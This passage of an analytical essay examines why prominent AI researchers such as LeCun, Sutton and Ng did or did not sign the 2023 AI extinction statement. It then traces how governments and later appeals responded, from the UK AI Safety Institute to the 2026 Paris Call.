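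LeCun knew safety researchers' arguments in detail from years of contact with them, and he used that knowledge to argue against them. In June 2023 he was one of two debaters who opposed Bengio and Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto, where, as Brownell notes, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Earlier ties could still have raised the odds of signing, since every tendency has exceptions. But an explanation of that kind can't predict whether LeCun in particular would sign, and he was one of the three people whose signature would have mattered most.

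### Richard Sutton

Sutton's closest academic colleagues, Barto and David Silver, both signed the extinction statement. Barto had supervised Sutton's doctorate and written the reinforcement learning textbook with him. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had been Sutton's doctoral student.

Sutton nevertheless refused Bengio's request to sign the pause letter and objected to the whole campaign, which he saw as a deliberate attempt to shift opinion. He told Brownell that Bengio and Hinton had "gone to the side of fear" and that he was extremely disappointed in both.

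Sutton's refusal shows the limits of earlier ties. Bengio's acquaintance with him led to a conversation about the pause letter, but Bengio could not offer a scenario that Sutton found plausible.

Barto shared Sutton's expertise and had no clear earlier link to safety researchers, yet he signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. If ties alone had decided who signed, Sutton would have signed and Barto would not have.

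### Andrew Ng

Andrew Ng co-founded Google's deep learning group and has taught machine learning to millions of people online. A week after the extinction statement appeared, he wrote in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He recognised the dangers of bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and the concentration of power, but he expected the benefits to be much larger.

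Ng collected several objections from other people. Christopher Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, thought that a large, quiet majority of the AI community was busy building useful software and did not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd". Ng also argued that regulators have limited time, and that working to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions, which he said no nuclear power had publicly considered handing over, leaves them less time for privacy, transparency or competition law. He thought technology companies would find those laws less convenient.

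He also suspected a moral panic. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever, and Musk, Gates and Hawking had raised the alarm about AI roughly ten years earlier, when deep learning was taking off. The fears of 2023 felt similar to him, but they were more intense and had "buy-in from prominent scientists". The elevator scare is poor evidence about AI, because other alarms have turned out to be right, but Ng was right that the scientists' support was new.

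Like LeCun, Ng had an older connection to the people he disagreed with. In 2000 he and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper about working out an agent's goal by watching its behavior. Russell later built his proposal for safe AI on much the same idea. Ng helped develop one of the main tools of AI safety before the field existed, and evidently drew no alarming conclusion from it.

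He still thought so highly of Hinton, Bengio and other signatories that he felt an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and he asked readers to suggest people who could explain the danger to him. He had received a list of names without an argument, and his respect for the people on it led him to look for one, which may be the most that familiar names can achieve with a scientist who disagrees.

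### Grants that did not lead to signatures

Critics worried that safety grants would buy agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced about $7 million for 37 research teams, with funding from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Two of the recipients, Manuela Veloso and Tom Dietterich, discussed the programme with Tegmark on American public radio, but neither is on the center's list of signatories.

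Other grant recipients did sign, including Russell, Selman, Vincent Conitzer and Michael Wellman, who were on the list by 31 May, and Moshe Vardi, who joined later. Receiving a grant therefore did not determine whether someone signed, and the institute had no obvious way to punish a professor eight years after paying the grant.

Vardi's signature is strange, because he had said that spring that doomsday was not upon us. He may have become more worried, or he may have thought that a remote danger still deserved priority. He might also have valued the statement for the attention it attracted, as he had valued the pause letter. We would need to know his reason before counting his signature as evidence for the ties explanation.

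### Signatories with no known tie

The 24 people in the last row of the first table are the best evidence for the capability explanation. They include Barto, Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the language researchers Diyi Yang and He He, and the German machine learning professor Frank Hutter. All of them knew enough about the technology to be surprised by GPT-4 on their own.

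Two others, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan, worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their signatures look like the independent alarm that the capability explanation predicts. But Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia, also signed, and he could easily have linked Chinese scientists to the organisers. The American lists would not record such a link, or a private conversation with a worried colleague, so someone's absence from the public record is weak evidence that they had no ties.

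### Ties and earlier worry

Even if better records proved that people with ties signed much more often, that would not show that the ties caused them to sign. Earlier worry about AI could have led people both to form ties and to sign.

A made-up example of 1,000 scientists, 200 of them worried about AI, shows how large the effect could be. Half of the worried scientists and one in eight of the others form ties with safety researchers. In 2023, half of the worried scientists and one in twenty of the others sign the statement. Ties don't influence anyone's decision to sign.

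| | Worried | Not worried | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | 100 | 100 | 55 | 27.5% |
| Without ties | 100 | 700 | 85 | 10.6% |

The scientists with ties sign more than two and a half times as often, even though the ties have no effect on signing. The rates differ only because half of the people with ties are worried, compared with one in eight of those without. The rising rates on the institute's 2015 page could have arisen the same way. Someone who went to Puerto Rico in January 2015, when the subject was still slightly embarrassing, was probably more concerned than someone who signed the letter after newspapers had covered it.

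The natural remedy is to compare scientists who were equally worried. In the example, half of the worried scientists sign whether they have ties or not, so the false effect disappears. But the worry has to be measured before the tie forms, and hardly anyone asked AI researchers about extinction before 2015. If a conversation with Russell in 2017 made a scientist more worried, and that worry led them to sign in 2023, then comparing scientists who were equally worried in 2022 would hide the influence that the ties explanation is about.

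Public statements record the earlier views of a few people. Bengio dismissed the fears about AI at the time he formed his tie to Krueger, so earlier worry cannot explain that tie. His history is perhaps the best evidence that ties mattered. Hinton had fewer ties and was already pessimistic about controlling AI in 2015, so his support for the statement can plausibly be explained without them.

Dawn Song's tie to Hendrycks is also useful evidence, because she may have taken him on without any thought of extinction. A professor of computer security has ordinary reasons to supervise a student who works on making machine learning reliable. Hendrycks's tie to his other adviser, Steinhardt, is a different kind of evidence, because Steinhardt had attended the Puerto Rico conference as a student and a shared interest in safety probably helped bring them together.

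### Eight years without a statement

Most of the ties in the first row of the first table were at least eight years old when the statement appeared, so they cannot by themselves explain why it came in 2023. But the network had since changed. Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, went to OpenAI to work on safety in the summer of 2022, and Samuel Bowman was publishing on the supervision of AI systems with Anthropic researchers that autumn. By May 2023, the network that Krueger and Hendrycks could call on was much larger than the one that had met in Puerto Rico, and more of its members worked at the leading companies. This growth could explain part of the timing, but it was gradual, whereas what scientists said publicly changed abruptly.

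It is also unclear whether anyone had asked scientists to sign such a statement earlier. There is no well-known case of an organiser asking senior scientists to sign a sentence about extinction in 2018 or 2019 and getting no signatures. The lack of an earlier statement could therefore mean that scientists were unwilling to sign one, or only that nobody had asked them.

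## What the signatures did for government attention and later appeals

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement came out with all three of their names on it. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and a government taskforce that already had £100 million. The Center for AI Safety therefore can't take credit for that funding or for introducing Sunak to the idea of existential risk, but its statement could still have changed how officials talked about the danger and whom they asked for advice.

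### What officials said

On 30 May Sunak retweeted the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he tells broadcasters that reports of an existential risk will concern people and that he wants to reassure them. He was plainly answering the statement, but the steps he cited, including his meeting with the chief executives and his talks with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan, had all come before it.

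The White House was vaguer. In *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), from the same day, a reporter asked whether President Biden agreed that AI poses an extinction risk "right up there with nuclear war". Jean-Pierre didn't say. She repeated that the country must first mitigate AI's risks, and mentioned that Biden and the vice president had recently hosted some chief executives. The reporter complained that it had "been months". Jean-Pierre attributed the letter to "Elon Musk and CEOs", but Musk had not signed it, so she had probably confused it with the pause letter.

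Jean-Pierre's answers at the two briefings were similar, although Krueger had contrasted her laughter at the earlier one with the gravity of the subject. Both times, she pointed to what the administration was already doing. The Independent reports that the earlier question quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had warned that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". Jean-Pierre chuckled, then said that the White House understood the concern and had had a "comprehensive blueprint in place" since October. Her tone had changed by 30 May, perhaps because it was harder to laugh at a warning from Hinton and Altman than at one from an expert the reporter didn't name.

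António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, went further on 12 June. He said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" and that the world had to take them seriously (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He did not name the statement, but *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) connected his remarks to it, and a reporter at the briefing asked him about the letter from 350 scientists. Guterres exaggerated what the signatories had endorsed, as the Center for AI Safety had in its press release.

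Guterres promised to appoint a scientific advisory board within days and to create an advisory body on AI after September. He also liked the idea of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though only member states could create one. His concern came both from the statement and from a recent meeting between OpenAI's chief executive and his senior managers. Most of the briefing was about hatred and lies online, and he warned that fear of a future catastrophe should not distract people from them.

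Two leaders later quoted the sentence in full. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did so before the European Parliament on 13 September, citing it as evidence of "very real threats" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She then proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, like the one that summarises climate science for governments. The statement may have helped her argue for the panel, but it cannot have prompted the European Union's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years earlier.

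Sunak relied on the statement most heavily in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October 2023. He described losing control of AI as one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said that because so many of the technology's developers were warning about such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

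This is the clearest case of an official giving the statement as a reason for a specific act. However, the institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak had funded before the statement appeared, and the statement contained no specific policy proposals. In June he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to UKTN's *Sunak wants UK to be 'geographical home of global AI safety'* (2023). By October he was refusing to "rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

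Guterres, von der Leyen and Sunak all stressed that AI developers were among those giving the warning. Guterres said the alarm was loudest from the developers, and von der Leyen listed developers ahead of academics when she described the signatories. Most of the signatories were academics, but a politician can more easily justify acting on a danger when the industry responsible admits it. The company leaders who had not signed the pause letter in March were therefore especially valuable to the organisers in May.

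### Bengio and Krueger in government

By September several of the people behind the statement were advising the British government. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that Bengio had joined its advisory board, along with the safety researcher Paul Christiano and the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Krueger was helping to plan the taskforce's research. Hendrycks and his colleagues at the Center for AI Safety were to help it work with other scientists before an international summit at Bletchley Park in November. The taskforce had also hired researchers who had worked at the Center for AI Safety and at Russell's center in Berkeley.

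Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, wrote that its government department employed only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI when he arrived in June. He needed experts quickly, and safety researchers had already studied the tests he wanted to run. When he introduced Bengio and Krueger, he mentioned Bengio's Turing Award and Krueger's research group at Cambridge, but not the statement. Their expertise may have been enough to get them the work, though the statement had made their concerns much better known.

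Brownell found that most of the organisations behind the Bletchley summit had links to effective altruism, and that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. Officials could therefore hear the case for AI risk from people working inside government, even if they had not read the statement.

At the end of the summit, on 2 November, Britain announced that Bengio would chair an international report on the science of advanced AI. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists his credentials as the Turing Award and a seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Britain did not cite the extinction statement as a reason for choosing him. Hinton and LeCun had the same prize, so the prize alone does not explain the choice. The government had quoted the statement a week earlier and may have preferred someone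 who took the risk seriously, or Bengio may have been willing to do a large amount of unpaid work.

His assignment was to summarise existing research without making recommendations on policy or regulation. Hogarth (2024) reports in *AI Safety Institute* that thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations discussed the project at the first meeting of its advisory panel. Such a range of governments would have found it much harder to agree on a report that included such recommendations.

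At the summit, nine leading companies also agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, and by February 2024 the institute had begun testing before release. Altman and Hassabis praised the institute. So did LeCun, who had refused to sign the statement. He said AI safety was "in dire need of reliable data" and that many of its existing studies were dubious. Someone who expects disaster and someone who expects the tests to disprove it can both want the tests, so people who disagreed about the risk of extinction still agreed on testing.

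François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, told Brownell after the summit that "everyone acknowledged" AI's potential existential risk and that governments were "determined to take action". But Krueger told Mattila that he had been "hoping for more of a change, more of a reaction from governments" after the statement, and that he went to work for the British government on the institute's founding team. Computer Weekly had described his role at the taskforce as consultative. Hogarth's description is closer to Krueger's, since he thanked Krueger for "a brilliant six months" helping to set up the taskforce and the institute.

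Krueger left in early 2024. He says he left mainly because he could not keep campaigning in public while he worked there and because he thought the institute's research and safety testing were inadequate to the danger. He believes that tests give false assurance because the methods are immature and will predictably fail. But he accepts that a test can show a system to be dangerous, which is useful for a government to learn before a release. His objection applies more strongly to officials who treat a passed test as proof of safety.

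Krueger told the Canadian committee that 2023 was a "watershed moment" but that the world was still not taking the necessary steps. He thinks ChatGPT's success made AI companies extremely powerful and therefore harder to regulate. If he is right, the new systems helped the organisers get signatures but also made it harder to get what they wanted from governments.

### Stronger demands and fewer executives

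A week before the Bletchley summit, Bengio, Hinton and 22 co-authors published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. The co-authors included Krueger, Russell, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan. Frank Hutter and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had signed the extinction statement without any known earlier tie to safety researchers, were also co-authors. Signing may have brought Hutter and Zhang into the network, though they could also have met their co-authors another way that year.

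None of the chief executives who had signed in May co-wrote the paper. This is weak evidence that they disagreed with it, because executives seldom write policy papers with professors. The companies at Bletchley accepted testing but did not adopt the paper's figure of one-third.

In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced a call for AI "red lines" at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people supported it at first, including Hinton, Bengio and ten Nobel laureates. Russell's centre at Berkeley was one of the three organisers. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that every country would forbid. They suggested several, such as systems that copy themselves without permission and AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice to governments, so they could still disagree about where the lines should go.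 Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed, but Altman did not.

Many of the best-known politicians who signed had already left office, including Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland. Serving officials were harder to persuade. Days after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Governments had not agreed on a global list of red lines by early December 2026.

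In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a more drastic statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could develop it safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. Steve Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, also signed.

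| Appeal | Hinton and Bengio | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Signed | All three signed | Make the risk a global priority |
| *Managing AI Risks*, October 2023 | Authors | Not authors | A third of research budgets for safety and ethics; powers to license and halt |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 |
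| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | A ban until two conditions are met |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | A pledge by governments and companies | OpenAI and Anthropic joined as companies; Google did not | Some outside testing and shared alerts |

The pause letter was both long and demanding, which makes the shorter superintelligence statement a useful comparison. At 30 words, it is only eight words longer than the extinction statement, so its length can hardly have deterred the executives. Its demand was the likelier obstacle, though other things had also changed since 2023, including American policy and the amount of money at stake.

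A ban would apply to every company, so the fear of being overtaken is a weaker excuse for not signing than it was for rejecting a voluntary pause. Perhaps the three chief executives thought nobody could enforce such a ban, or believed they could build superintelligence safely before scientists reached a consensus. Either view is consistent with having signed the 2023 statement.

Some of the companies returned to sign a later, milder appeal. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The companies promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, whose AI laboratory Hassabis leads,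 did not sign, and neither did Meta, the United States or China. The Paris Call is more practical than the extinction statement because it names actions for companies to take, but each company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate.

Hinton and Bengio kept signing appeals as the demands grew, but the three chief executives did not. All three had attended the 2017 Asilomar conference with Bengio, so knowing safety researchers does not explain the difference. The professors could call for a ban without having to close a company of their own. They might have supported strong measures even if they had run companies, but we cannot tell from their later signatures.

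Krueger now runs Evitable, which campaigns to end the race to superintelligence. His interview with Mattila shows how people can accept the comparison with nuclear war and still reject the policy. Mattila supports strict international controls on nuclear weapons, but he does not think that more intelligent software is obviously an existential threat. He fears that controls on AI would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business, and he wants a convincing account of the danger before he accepts such controls.

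Krueger shares some of that fear. He told Mattila that requiring humans to approve important decisions would take unprecedented surveillance, because anyone can run software on a personal computer. He would rather remove advanced chips, the data centres that house them and the means of making more, and leave people their ordinary devices. That would require less surveillance of individuals, but it would also dismantle much of what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use to train their models.
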